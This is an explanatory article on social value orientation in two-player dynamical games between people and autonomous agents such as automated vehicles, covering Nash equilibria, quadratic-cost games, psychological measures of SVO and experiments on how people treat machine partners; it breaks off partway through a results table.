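# Social value orientation in two-player dynamical games between people and autonomous agents

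## The game a person and a machine play

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from social psychology of how much weight a person puts on another's outcome relative to their own. Psychologists often write it as an angle. Since 2019, engineers have used this angle to describe the people whom automated vehicles and other robots meet and to set how considerate the machines should be. The mathematical setting is a two-player dynamical game in which a person and a machine act over time and together steer a shared system, such as the traffic at a junction. Each player has a cost function that depends on both players' actions.

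The standard example is a left turn across oncoming traffic. An automated car is waiting to turn as a human driver approaches from the other direction, with no signal requiring the driver to stop. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) consider two cases in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. If the driver intends to keep going, the automated car has to wait. If the driver slows down to let it through, it can turn, and waiting wastes the gap. The driver faces the same problem, since slowing down only helps if the automated car then turns. To choose well, each has to predict what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other predicts.

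Many robots avoid this circularity by forecasting what everyone else will do and then planning their own path around the forecast. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, explain the problem with this at an intersection, where other road users' decisions depend on what the car does. A car that treats its forecast as fixed cannot account for the fact that edging forward would make someone else brake. Worse, it may rely on a forecast that a pedestrian will get out of the way.

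Constant caution can also cause problems. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian traffic incidents in which human drivers had rear-ended the automated vehicle in 57% of crashes, in many cases because it did something they had not anticipated. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a milder version of this problem in San Francisco. For years its cars would wait if they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else. By late 2025 the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt the traffic around them, its product manager Chris Ludwick told Bindley (2025) in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. How assertive a car should be depends on how much its delay should count against everyone else's, and reasoning about that requires writing down the game.

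### Costs, best responses and equilibrium

A cost is a number that a player tries to make small. For a driver, it might add up delay, hard braking and closeness to other cars. Economists more often use rewards or utilities, which players try to make large. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and *Smooth Game Theory* (Fridovich-Keil, 2024) follows the engineers' convention of using costs. Player 1 chooses action u₁ and player 2 chooses action u₂, and their costs are J₁(u₁, u₂) and J₂(u₁, u₂). Each cost depends on both actions. If each depended only on that player's own action, the players would have two separate planning problems instead of a game.

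Player 1's best response to u₂ is the action that minimises J₁ while u₂ stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions (u₁\*, u₂\*) in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing their own action alone:

J₁(u₁\*, u₂\*) ≤ J₁(u₁, u₂\*) for every u₁

J₂(u₁\*, u₂\*) ≤ J₂(u₁\*, u₂) for every u₂

An equilibrium can be bad for both players. In Fridovich-Keil's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each serve two years if both confess and one year if both stay quiet. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, and each serves two years instead of the one they would serve if both stayed quiet.

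A game can also have more than one equilibrium. In Fridovich-Keil's example, two office mates dislike both commuting and working alone. Both staying at home is an equilibrium, and so is both going in. Similarly, at a narrow crossing, either car could go first while the other waits, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one does.

The order of arrival sometimes determines who leads. Schwarting and colleagues point out that cars arriving one after another at a four-way stop fit a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower responds to it. They chose a simultaneous game, and therefore the Nash equilibrium, because it is unclear who leads in much of traffic.

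Predicting people's behaviour with the Nash equilibrium requires the strong assumption that both players minimise the costs the modeller has written down. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, a study of pairs of drivers merging, lists this assumption of rationality among the features of existing game-theoretic traffic models. The assumption needs testing, and the mathematics below cannot confirm it.

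### Time, and why the costs are quadratic

The definitions so far would fit a game that is over in an instant. In a dynamical game play goes on over time, and a state links each moment to the next. The state contains whatever one needs to know about the present to work out how future actions will play out; in traffic that is mostly positions and speeds. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *On Two-Player Scalar Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Games*, study about the smallest case there is, in which the state is a single number s that both players push:

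sₜ₊₁ = a·sₜ + u₁,ₜ + u₂,ₜ

At each step, a player's penalty grows with the square of s and the square of their own push. Each player therefore does better if the other does the pushing needed to bring s back to zero.

In a game that unfolds over time, each player can either commit to a whole sequence of actions at the start, which is called open-loop play, or choose each action based on the current state, which is called feedback play. According to Chiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge*, open-loop equilibria could take less computation to find, while feedback equilibria often capture more complex interaction.

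In a quadratic game each player's cost is a quadratic function of both players' actions, built from squares, products and linear terms. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, write it as

Jᵢ(u) = ½ uᵀMᵢu + cᵢᵀu

where u stacks the two players' actions into one list, Mᵢ is a table of weights on the squares and products, and cᵢ holds the weights on the linear terms.

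Quadratic costs are convenient because their slopes are linear. At an equilibrium, the slope of J₁ in player 1's own action and the slope of J₂ in player 2's are both zero. This gives as many linear equations as unknowns, and their solution is an equilibrium provided each player's cost curves upwards in that player's own action (otherwise the point of zero slope would be a peak). There is usually exactly one solution, so an ordinary quadratic game cannot represent the standoff over who goes first, which has two equilibria.

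An open-loop game over many time steps reduces to the same form if its dynamics are linear and its costs quadratic, because one can stack all the steps into a single long action. Feedback play is harder because the equations are no longer linear, even in the one-number game of Cavalagli and colleagues. If two identical players weigh the state and their own effort equally and do not discount the future, that game has three stable equilibria once the factor a exceeds about 2.41 in absolute value. The state would then more than double in size at every step if neither player acted.

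Real costs are seldom quadratic, but a smooth cost is approximately quadratic close to any given point. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use this in an algorithm that simulates the players' current plans, approximates the motion as linear and the costs as quadratic, solves the resulting game, moves the plans a small way towards the solution, and repeats. On a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, it converged in under a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop. They note that it is not guaranteed to converge from every starting point, and that taking the full step often makes it diverge. When it does converge, it has found an equilibrium of the last approximation, which may not be even a local equilibrium of the original game. A result about quadratic games therefore carries over to other smooth costs near the point of approximation, but is less reliable the further the players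 move from that point.

### The two-position game

A small example makes all of this concrete. Two players each choose a position on a line. Each has a target and wants to stay near it, and each also wants distance from the other. One can picture two vehicles about to pass each other on a road without lane markings, each choosing how far to keep to its side. The costs are

J₁ = ½q(u₁ − r₁)² − ½p(u₁ − u₂)²

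J₂ = ½q(u₂ − r₂)² − ½p(u₁ − u₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the targets, q is the weight on staying near one's own target, and p is the weight on distance apart. The minus sign means a wider gap lowers both costs. Calderone and Oishi use the same two terms in a simulation of two agents on crossing paths, with a weight of 20 on tracking the desired path for most of the run and 6 on keeping apart. The two-position game uses those weights but omits time and the second dimension.

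Setting the slope of J₁ with respect to u₁ to zero gives q(u₁ − r₁) − p(u₁ − u₂) = 0, and therefore player 1's best response:

u₁ = (q·r₁ − p·u₂) / (q − p)

This requires q to be larger than p. If distance mattered more than the target, player 1's cost would fall forever in one direction and there would be no best response at all. Player 2's best response has the same form with the labels swapped. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves an equation for the gap alone:

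u₁ − u₂ = q / (q − 2p) × (r₁ − r₂)

Adding them shows that the midpoint between the players stays at the midpoint between their targets.

If q = 20 and the targets are 0.5 and −0.5, the desired gap is 1. With p = 2, the equilibrium gap is 20/16 = 1.25, and the players stand at 0.625 and −0.625. With p = 6, it is 20/8 = 2.5, and they stand at 1.25 and −1.25. Tripling p, the weight on distance, multiplies the excess over the desired gap by six, from 0.25 to 1.5.

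The disproportion arises because each player moves further away in response to the other moving further away. Suppose that p = 6 and player 2 starts at the target, −0.5. Player 1's best response is 0.93. Player 2's best response to that is −1.11, and player 1's best response to that is 1.19. The players continue outwards in ever smaller steps until they settle at 1.25 and −1.25.

That is odd behaviour for a driver, and it comes from the shape of the cost. The term −½p(u₁ − u₂)² makes each additional unit of distance worth more than the last. A realistic penalty for closeness would be highest when the two positions coincide and would level off as they moved apart. The downward parabola resembles such a penalty near its peak but never levels off. In a simulation of three people changing places in a narrow hallway, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used a penalty that is zero beyond a set distance.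 The gap of 1.25 is therefore more realistic for two vehicles than the gap of 2.5. As p approaches 10, the formula's denominator goes to zero and the gap grows without limit, which is impossible on a real road.

If player 1 moves outwards by another 0.01 from the equilibrium with p = 2, player 1's own cost rises by 0.0009 and player 2's falls by about 0.025, nearly thirty times as much. Player 1 has no reason to make this move if player 1 gives no weight to player 2's cost, but many people would make it anyway.

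### The orientation angle

The angle is a way of letting the other's cost count. Player 1, with orientation angle θ₁, minimises

cos θ₁ · J₁ + sin θ₁ · J₂

and player 2 does the same with θ₂ and the costs exchanged. Four positions on the scale have names:

| Orientation | Angle | Weight on own cost | Weight on other's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
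| Selfish | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

A prosocial player weighs both costs equally and so tries to lower the joint cost, their sum. A competitive player wants to do better than the other player, and will accept a higher cost if the other's rises by more. Psychologists also call the selfish position individualistic or egoistic. These orientations are points on a continuum. At 30°, for example, a player gives the other's cost a little over half the weight of their own.

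When both angles are 0°, the formula returns the original costs, so the gaps of 1.25 and 2.5 are those of the selfish equilibrium. For any other pair of angles, the SVO equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of the reweighted costs.

The angle was first used to describe how people divide resources between themselves and someone else. *RACE-SM* (2024), a study of automated merging, traces it to a ring proposed by the psychologists Griesinger and Livingston, which plots a person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical, so that a preference becomes a direction. Two papers brought the angle to vehicle control in November 2019. Schwarting and colleagues put it into a driving game and inferred drivers' angles from how they moved. *Sharing is Caring* (Buckman and colleagues, 2019) used it to help decide when two automated vehicles at an intersection could swap places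 in a first-come, first-served queue. Others combined the angle with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to vary how vehicles treat pedestrians and each other. More recently, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes a way to compute the angle moment by moment from the motion of two agents.

Most of this work studies how vehicles behave in a particular task. In November 2024, Calderone and Oishi studied how the two players' angles affect the equilibrium of a two-player quadratic game in general. They found that the equilibrium can shift a long way, and that at some pairs of angles between 0° and 90°, where each player tries to help the other, the equilibrium actions become infinitely large.

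## How cooperative and competitive people are, and how that is measured

How much those infinite equilibria matter depends on people's angles. A player does the other a favour if tan θ exceeds the favour's cost to the player divided by its benefit to the other. In the two-position game, the small outward move helps player 2 nearly thirty times as much as it costs player 1, so player 1 needs an angle of only about 2° to make it. A favour that costs one player as much as it saves the other requires an angle of 45°. Psychologists have studied for decades which favours people will do, nearly always using points or money.

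### From a circle to six sliders

Griesinger and Livingston (1973) represent a person's social value orientation as an angle θ on a circle. A person with angle θ values an option that gives reward x to themselves and reward y to the other person at x cos θ + y sin θ. If they could pick any point on a circle around the origin, they would choose the one in direction θ, so in principle a single choice would reveal the angle.

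Liebrand and McClintock's ring measure of 1988 breaks that choice into 24 smaller ones, each between two neighbouring points on the circle. A sample item in UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* is a choice between $14.50 for oneself with a loss of $3.90 for the other, and $13.00 for oneself with a loss of $7.00 for the other. The $14.50 option is better for both people, but someone who mainly wants to be ahead will take the $13.00, because it gives a lead of $20.00 instead of $18.40. Someone with an angle of about −26° would find the two options equally attractive. The researcher adds up the amounts the participant chose for themselves and for the other person over all 24 choices. These two totals form a vector, and its direction is the participant's angle.

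The slider measure has largely replaced the ring. In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) started from four points representing ideal types: 50 for oneself and 100 for the other (altruistic), 85 and 85 (prosocial), 100 and 50 (individualistic), and 85 and 15 (competitive). Six straight lines connect these points, and the participant marks a favourite point on each line. The table shows the six lines with one invented participant's choices.

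| Line | From (self / other) | To (self / other) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 85 |
| 2 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| 3 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| 4 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 15 | 68 / 58 |
| 5 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 88 / 63 |
| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | 93 / 68 |

On average this participant takes 86.5 and gives 68.2. The circle's centre is at 50 and 50, so one subtracts 50 from each average before working out the angle:

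θ = arctan((68.2 − 50) / (86.5 − 50)) = arctan(0.498) ≈ 26.5°

Murphy and colleagues classify people who score between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, so this participant just qualifies. Altruists score above that range, individualists between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitors below −12.04°. The boundaries are at unusual angles because the six lines cover only part of the circle. A perfect altruist scores 61.39° instead of 90°, and a perfect competitor −16.26° instead of −45°.

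For the same reason, a slider score copied into a cost function is only a rough indication of θ. Someone who values options at x cos θ + y sin θ has no reason to stop in the middle of a line, since one end is always at least as good. On line 5, for instance, such a person takes 100 / 50 if θ is below 45° and 50 / 100 if it is above. Across all six lines, every θ between 0° and about 22° produces a score of 7.8°, and every θ between about 23° and 45° produces 37.1°. A player at 2°, who would barely make the small move in the two-position game, therefore gets the same score as a player at 20°. No single θ explains the choices of the invented participant above, who stopped partway along three lines.

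### How people are distributed

The largest comparison, *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024), covers 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. On the slider measure, 55.8% were prosocial, 41.6% individualistic and 2.7% competitive. The same people also took the older triple-dominance test, which consists of nine choices among three options, such as 480 each, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other person, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other person. People are classified only if they make at least six choices of the same kind, and 17% did not. Of the rest, 53.9% were prosocial, 32.4% individualistic and 13.7% competitive.

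Both tests classify a little over half of people as prosocial, but the triple-dominance test classifies five times as many people as competitors as the slider does. Liu and colleagues trace much of the difference to the slider's design. Only lines 1 and 2 have an option that a competitor would prefer and an individualist would not. On the other four, both prefer the same end of the line, so many competitors get an individualist's score. The triple-dominance test offers a competitive option every time, and Liu and colleagues say this may encourage competitiveness as well as measure it. The true share of competitors probably lies between the two figures. The difference matters for road traffic because one driver in seven wanting to beat the other is a much bigger problem than one in forty.

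Altruists are very rare. In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) gave the slider to American online workers six times between 2015 and 2019, starting with 1,009 people. Only one person ever scored as an altruist, on one occasion. The average angle was 23.9°, but the scores cluster near 10° and 35°, close to the consistent choosers' 7.8° and 37.1°. A simulation that gives every person an angle of 24° would therefore represent few people accurately.

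Another reason to be wary of that average is that someone who left all six sliders in the middle would score almost the same, 22.6°. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, found that the slider sorts random answers unevenly among the types. The geometry suggests this is because careless answers mostly fall near the border between individualistic and prosocial, and almost never among the competitors or altruists. In Liu and colleagues' data, about 10% of participants gave answers that implied no consistent ranking of the four types.

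### How stable the angle is, and what it predicts

When Murphy and colleagues measured 46 people twice, a week apart, the two sets of slider angles correlated at 0.915. The ring measure's correlation was 0.599 over two weeks. The slider's correlation is lower in larger samples and over longer gaps. Frei and colleagues cite 0.79 after a week among online workers and about 0.70 after three months among students, and in their own panel they found 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Slider scores are more stable than people's choices in single economic games, but less stable than their answers to a short personality questionnaire.

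People's answers are more stable on some of the six lines than on others. Over four years, their answers correlated at 0.55 on line 4, which runs from altruism to competition, but only at 0.24 on line 3, which runs from an equal split to an altruistic sacrifice. Frei and colleagues conclude that whether someone considers the other person at all is fairly fixed, while the degree varies more with the situation. This complicates game models, because their equilibrium depends on how much people consider each other.

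Researchers usually test whether the angle predicts behaviour by using a social dilemma, a game with the same conflict as the prisoner's dilemma, where staying quiet counts as cooperating. In *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009) combined 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. If half of all people are prosocial and half cooperate, this correlation implies that 65% of prosocials and 35% of the others cooperate. Orientation therefore helps predict a stranger's choice, but the prediction would be wrong about a third of the time.

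The correlation was 0.23 when participants played for real money and 0.39 when they did not. The paid figure seems the better guide to situations in which being considerate means giving something up. It is close to the 0.24 that Murphy and colleagues found when 100 people took the slider test and then played a prisoner's dilemma with a chance of payment.

Newer work has found similar results. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.32 between SVO and cooperation, based on 39 studies with 5,521 participants. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) looked at a wide range of personality traits and many kinds of game, and found average correlations with prosocial behaviour between −0.18 and 0.26. SVO is a relatively good predictor by comparison, but personality in general predicts only moderately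 well what someone will do in one particular encounter. A robot that meets a driver for five seconds also has no questionnaire results to use, which is one reason engineers try to infer the SVO angle from the driver's motion.

### What one angle leaves out

Two prosocial people can have the same slider score even if one wants to maximise the total and the other wants to make the two shares equal. On the six lines, these aims can produce nearly the same score. Someone who always picks the most equal split scores 37.48°, and someone who maximises the total scores between 37.09° and 52.91°. Murphy and colleagues therefore added nine optional lines that separate the two aims. One runs from 100 / 50 to 70 / 100. Someone who wants the largest total picks 70 / 100, while someone who wants equality picks about 81 each, even though the total falls from 170 to about 162. The 79 consistently prosocial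 people in their samples divided roughly in half between the two aims.

The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed the best-known formula for a dislike of inequality in 1999. If player 1 receives x₁ and player 2 receives x₂, player 1's satisfaction is

U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

Here α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α, so people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead.

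The table shows how much a person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 values three splits when they can keep an equal split of 50 each or swap it for another. It also shows the values of those splits for a prosocial and a selfish angle.

| Self / other | Fehr–Schmidt | Angle of 45° | Angle of 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50.0 | 70.7 | 50 |
| 55 / 90 | 37.5 | 102.5 | 55 |
| 55 / 20 | 46.3 | 53.0 | 55 |

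The Fehr–Schmidt player refuses both swaps. The prosocial player accepts 55 / 90 and refuses 55 / 20, and the selfish player accepts both. No angle makes a player refuse both, because a player refuses 55 / 90, which is better for both people, only at an angle below −7°, and refuses 55 / 20 only at an angle above 9°.

The conflict arises because a person who dislikes inequality behaves like someone with two angles, switching between them when the shares are equal. Rearranging the formula gives U₁ = (1 − β)x₁ + βx₂ while player 1 is ahead, which corresponds to an angle of 18.4° for β = 0.25. While player 1 is behind, it gives U₁ = (1 + α)x₁ − αx₂, or −18.4° for α = 0.5. A driver like this might let one car in and then block the next after losing time. Such a person is difficult to model in a quadratic game because the cost has a kink at the point of equality and is no longer quadratic.

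Some people value equality more than the Fehr–Schmidt formula allows. *How do individuals evaluate and respond to pro-equality decision makers?* (Zhang, Deng and Zhu, 2017) describes earlier experiments by Eek and Gärling in which prosocial participants preferred 500 each to 600 for themselves and 500 for the other person. A Fehr–Schmidt player with β below 1 would take the 600.

A fixed angle also omits reciprocity, the tendency to treat others according to how they have behaved. Zhang and colleagues gave 175 Chinese students a questionnaire that a partner had supposedly filled in. In some copies the partner had always chosen equal splits, and in others the most profitable option. The students then chose from the same options, and those whose partner had chosen equal splits did so more often. A fixed angle predicts no difference between the groups, because their options were identical.

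The framing of a task has a similar effect. Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016), in *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, note that the first published experiment on SVO changed people's orientation by calling the other player either a "partner" or an "opponent". In their own experiment, two players took turns choosing whether to continue or end a game. Continuing slightly reduced a player's own payoff and raised the other player's by more. Players with no assigned goal played much like those primed to compete. A driver's SVO angle when merging may therefore depend on whether the driver sees merging as a contest at the time.

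Pletzer and colleagues found that expecting the other player to cooperate has a correlation of 0.63 with cooperating, twice that of SVO. Prosocial people expect more cooperation from others, and this accounts for a bit over a third of the link between SVO and behaviour. Individualists and competitors also cooperate more when they expect cooperation, which one would not predict if they only wanted to exploit a willing partner.

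A prisoner's dilemma in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) shows how poorly a fixed angle accounts for this. Both players get 70 if they cooperate and 30 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 100. Let w = tan θ be the weight on the other's payoff relative to one's own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 70 + 70w and defecting is worth 100. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 100w and defecting is worth 30 + 30w. In both cases, the two choices are worth the same when w = 3/7, an angle of 23°. A player should therefore cooperate above 23° and defect below it, whatever they expect the other player to do.

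Of the 59 participants who expected their human partner to cooperate, 42 cooperated. Of the 41 who expected their partner to defect, only 7 cooperated. Reciprocity would explain this, since many people are willing to cooperate only if their partner does too. Alternatively, people who intend to defect may assume that others will do the same. Pletzer and colleagues think that expectations mostly influence choices rather than the other way around, partly because the correlation between the two is the same whether researchers ask about expectations before or after the choice.

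In other games, beliefs about what the other player will do matter even to a player with a fixed angle. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator pays only 80 instead of 100. A player then needs an angle of at least 8° to cooperate with a cooperator, but at least 31° to cooperate with a defector. For two players at 20°, both cooperating and both defecting are therefore equilibria. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, proves a version of this for players who do not know each other's level of altruism. When the loss from being exploited outweighs the gain from exploiting, the same payoffs and the same accurate beliefs about how altruistic people are can support both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium assumes that each player correctly expects what the other does, but two strangers who meet once have had no opportunity to learn what to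 expect.

### Whether people extend this to machines

All of these measurements concern how people treat other people. Karpus and colleagues asked whether people treat a machine the same way, and if not, whether the reason is distrust or a willingness to take advantage of it. They told participants they would play either an anonymous human or an AI system whose developers were building it to reason like a human.

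The trust game separates the two explanations best. The first player can end the game with 30 each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. By then the first player has already cooperated, so the second player no longer has to trust them. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when their partner was human and 34% when it was an AI. Yet they had expected the AI to be about as cooperative as the human (83% against 79%).

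The equal split is worth choosing for a second player whose social value orientation angle is 23° or above, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the angle alone explains people's choices, the share of people above 23° fell from 75% to 34% when the partner was a machine. Some of that drop may instead come from people reciprocating less with machines, since the second player is also responding to a kind act.

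The pattern held, but more weakly, in games where both players chose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with humans and 36% with AI. In chicken, where the worst outcome occurs when neither player gives way, 69% cooperated with humans and 56% with AI. Of these games, chicken is the most similar to two cars meeting at a narrow crossing. Again, participants did not expect significantly less cooperation from the AI.

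A desire to beat the machine could also produce these results. Karpus and colleagues tested this with a stag hunt, in which both players get 100 if they cooperate, and a player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does. Someone who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead by 50 to 0 but gets 50 less than by cooperating, so only someone with an angle below about −27° would prefer to defect. The cooperation rate was 86% with humans and 80% with AI, a difference that could easily be chance. People seem to have become more selfish towards the machine without becoming competitive, which means that their angles moved towards 0° and mostly stopped there.

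Participants also reported guilt after exploiting a human but not after exploiting an AI, though this may not hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus and a partly different group compared the United States with Japan. The Americans again cooperated less with machines than with people, while the Japanese cooperated equally with both and felt as bad about exploiting a machine as a person. Two countries are too few to show which is the exception, but a car maker can't assume that an angle measured in California applies in Tokyo.

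How people treat a machine partner also depends on who receives its earnings. Experimenters have handled this in very different ways and have often told participants nothing about it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed more than 160 studies and then varied the arrangement in an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants with a machine partner showed much stronger social preferences, and more reciprocity, when they knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew that nobody would. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give away, telling people about a human recipient almost doubled what they were willing to share compared with telling them nothing, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*.

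When the instructions didn't specify whether a person would receive the machine's earnings, people gave the machine little. From survey answers and a follow-up study with 150 people, von Schenk and colleagues conclude that participants conveniently assumed nobody would lose by this. Much of the apparent coldness towards machines may therefore be uncertainty about whether a person benefits, which people resolve in their own favour.

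In traffic, how drivers treat an autonomous car usually affects a person. A robotaxi passenger loses time when another driver cuts in, as a human driver would, but a robotaxi on its way to a pickup is empty, and other drivers can find it hard to tell the difference. If the laboratory results carry over to the road, drivers will show less consideration to an occupied robotaxi than they would if its passenger were driving, though making the passenger visible should help. The experiments did not involve driving, so the size of the effect on the road is unknown. In the game, θ therefore describes a person's orientation toward a particular other player, and the same driver may need a smaller θ for an autonomous car than for a human-driven one.

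## How the orientation angle changes the costs and the equilibrium

For either player i, the reweighted cost is cos θᵢ · Jᵢ + sin θᵢ · J₋ᵢ, where J₋ᵢ is the other player's cost. Calderone and Oishi restrict the angle to between −90° and 90°, because outside that range players would want to raise their own cost. (One caption in their paper gives the selfish angle as 90°, a misprint for 0°.)

Multiplying a player's whole cost by a positive number does not change which action minimises it, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. Below 90°, dividing the cost by cos θᵢ simplifies the algebra. Player i then minimises Jᵢ + wᵢJ₋ᵢ, where wᵢ = tan θᵢ is the relative weight on the other player's cost. Equal steps in the angle do not change this weight equally, since it rises by 0.18 from 0° to 10° and by 2.92 from 70° to 80°.

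Weighted sums like this are older than their use in robotics. According to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), most models of SVO are linear in the two outcomes. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) traces the idea to the 1880s, when Francis Edgeworth gave one's own payoff a weight between 0 and 1 and the other's payoff the remainder. Computer scientists often combine a player's own cost with the social cost instead. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), a player minimises (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times the social cost. If the social cost is the joint cost J₁ + J₂, player 1 minimises J₁ + αJ₂, so α is the same as tan θ. That paper calls a player with α = 1 entirely altruistic, but the same player is only prosocial on the angle scale.

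| Player 1 minimises | Selfish | Between | Equal weights | Only the other's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ · J₁ + sin θ · J₂ | θ = 0° | θ = 30° | θ = 45° | θ = 90° |
| (1 − ξ) · J₁ + ξ · J₂ | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.37 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 |
| (1 − α) · J₁ + α · (J₁ + J₂) | α = 0 | α = 0.58 | α = 1 | not possible |

### The equations for the SVO equilibrium

To find the equilibrium for any pair of angles, it helps to sort the terms of each cost by whose action they contain. If each player's action is a single number, the costs of a quadratic game are

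J₁ = ½A₁u₁² + B₁u₁u₂ + ½D₁u₂² + a₁u₁ + b₁u₂

J₂ = ½A₂u₂² + B₂u₁u₂ + ½D₂u₁² + a₂u₂ + b₂u₁

plus constants that do not matter. A and a belong to the player's own action, D and b to the other's action, and B to the product of the two. When the actions are lists of numbers, A, B and D become blocks of the matrix M, and a and b become lists. In the two-position game, A is q − p, B is p, D is −p, a is −q times the player's own target, and b is zero.

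A selfish player 1 sets the slope of J₁ in u₁ to zero, which gives A₁u₁ + B₁u₂ + a₁ = 0. The terms with D₁ and b₁ have dropped out, because they depend only on u₂, which player 1 cannot change. Once player 1 cares about J₂, the slope of J₂ in u₁ counts too, and that slope contains D₂ and b₂. Doing the same for player 2 gives the two equations of the SVO equilibrium:

(cos θ₁ · A₁ + sin θ₁ · D₂) u₁ + (cos θ₁ · B₁ + sin θ₁ · B₂) u₂ = −(cos θ₁ · a₁ + sin θ₁ · b₂)

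(cos θ₂ · B₂ + sin θ₂ · B₁) u₁ + (cos θ₂ · A₂ + sin θ₂ · D₁) u₂ = −(cos θ₂ · a₂ + sin θ₂ · b₁)

Calderone and Oishi write the same system for actions of any length and solve it by inverting the matrix on the left.

An engineer who models selfish players can get D wrong, or leave it out, without noticing. Suppose the engineer drops the square of the other player's position from each player's distance term in the two-position game, so that player 1's term becomes −½pu₁² + pu₁u₂. With q = 20 and p = 2, selfish players still end up 1.25 apart, but two prosocial players end up 1.43 apart instead of the correct 1.67. Watching selfish people therefore can't reveal D. One has to know how much each player minds what the other does, including effects that player can't change. In a dynamical game D is usually present, because the other player's actions move the shared state on which one's own cost depends.

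### When a player has no best response

The reweighted cost must still curve upwards in the player's own action. For a player with angle θᵢ this requires

cos θᵢ · Aᵢ + sin θᵢ · D₋ᵢ > 0

or, when actions are lists, that this matrix be positive definite, meaning that the cost curves upwards in every direction in which the player could change the action. The selfish game already requires Aᵢ to be positive. If D₋ᵢ is positive as well, the condition holds at every angle from 0° to 90°. If D₋ᵢ is negative, or a matrix that curves downwards in at least one direction, there is a cut-off angle above which the player has no best response.

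Wanting distance makes D negative. In the two-position game the condition becomes tan θᵢ < (q − p)/p, so the cut-off is 83.7° for p = 2 and 66.8° for p = 6. In Calderone and Oishi's crossing-paths simulation, on which the p = 6 case is modelled, each player's cost has a minimum at angles up to 67.5°. Above the cut-off, player 1 cares so much about the other's wish for distance that moving away always seems worthwhile, however far player 1 already is from the target.

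The equations still have solutions above the cut-off, but those solutions can maximize the players' reweighted costs instead of minimizing them. If both players are perfect altruists (90°), each considers only the other's cost, and the slopes are zero wherever the two players are in the same place. Each reweighted cost is at its peak there, so each player is in the position that is worst for the other. A program that solves the linear system without checking the curvature would wrongly report this as an equilibrium.

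### The two-position game at any pair of angles

In the two-position game, player 1's position enters player 2's cost only through the distance between them. Caring about player 2 therefore amounts to wanting more distance. Player 1's equation becomes

q(u₁ − r₁) = (1 + tan θ₁) · p · (u₁ − u₂)

and player 2's has the same form. A prosocial player behaves like a selfish player for whom distance counts double. Subtracting player 2's equation from player 1's gives the gap when the targets are 1 apart:

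gap = q / (q − p(2 + tan θ₁ + tan θ₂))

The angles also determine how far each player moves to make room for the other. Player 1 ends up (1 + tan θ₁) · p · gap / q beyond the target, so the more considerate player moves further and the midpoint between the players shifts to that player's side.

The table uses q = 20 and p = 2, with targets at 0.5 and −0.5. The costs are the original J₁ and J₂, before reweighting. They are negative because the distance term is subtracted. Lower costs are better.

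| θ₁, θ₂ | Player 1's position | Player 2's position | Gap | J₁ | J₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 0° | 0.63 | −0.63 | 1.25 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
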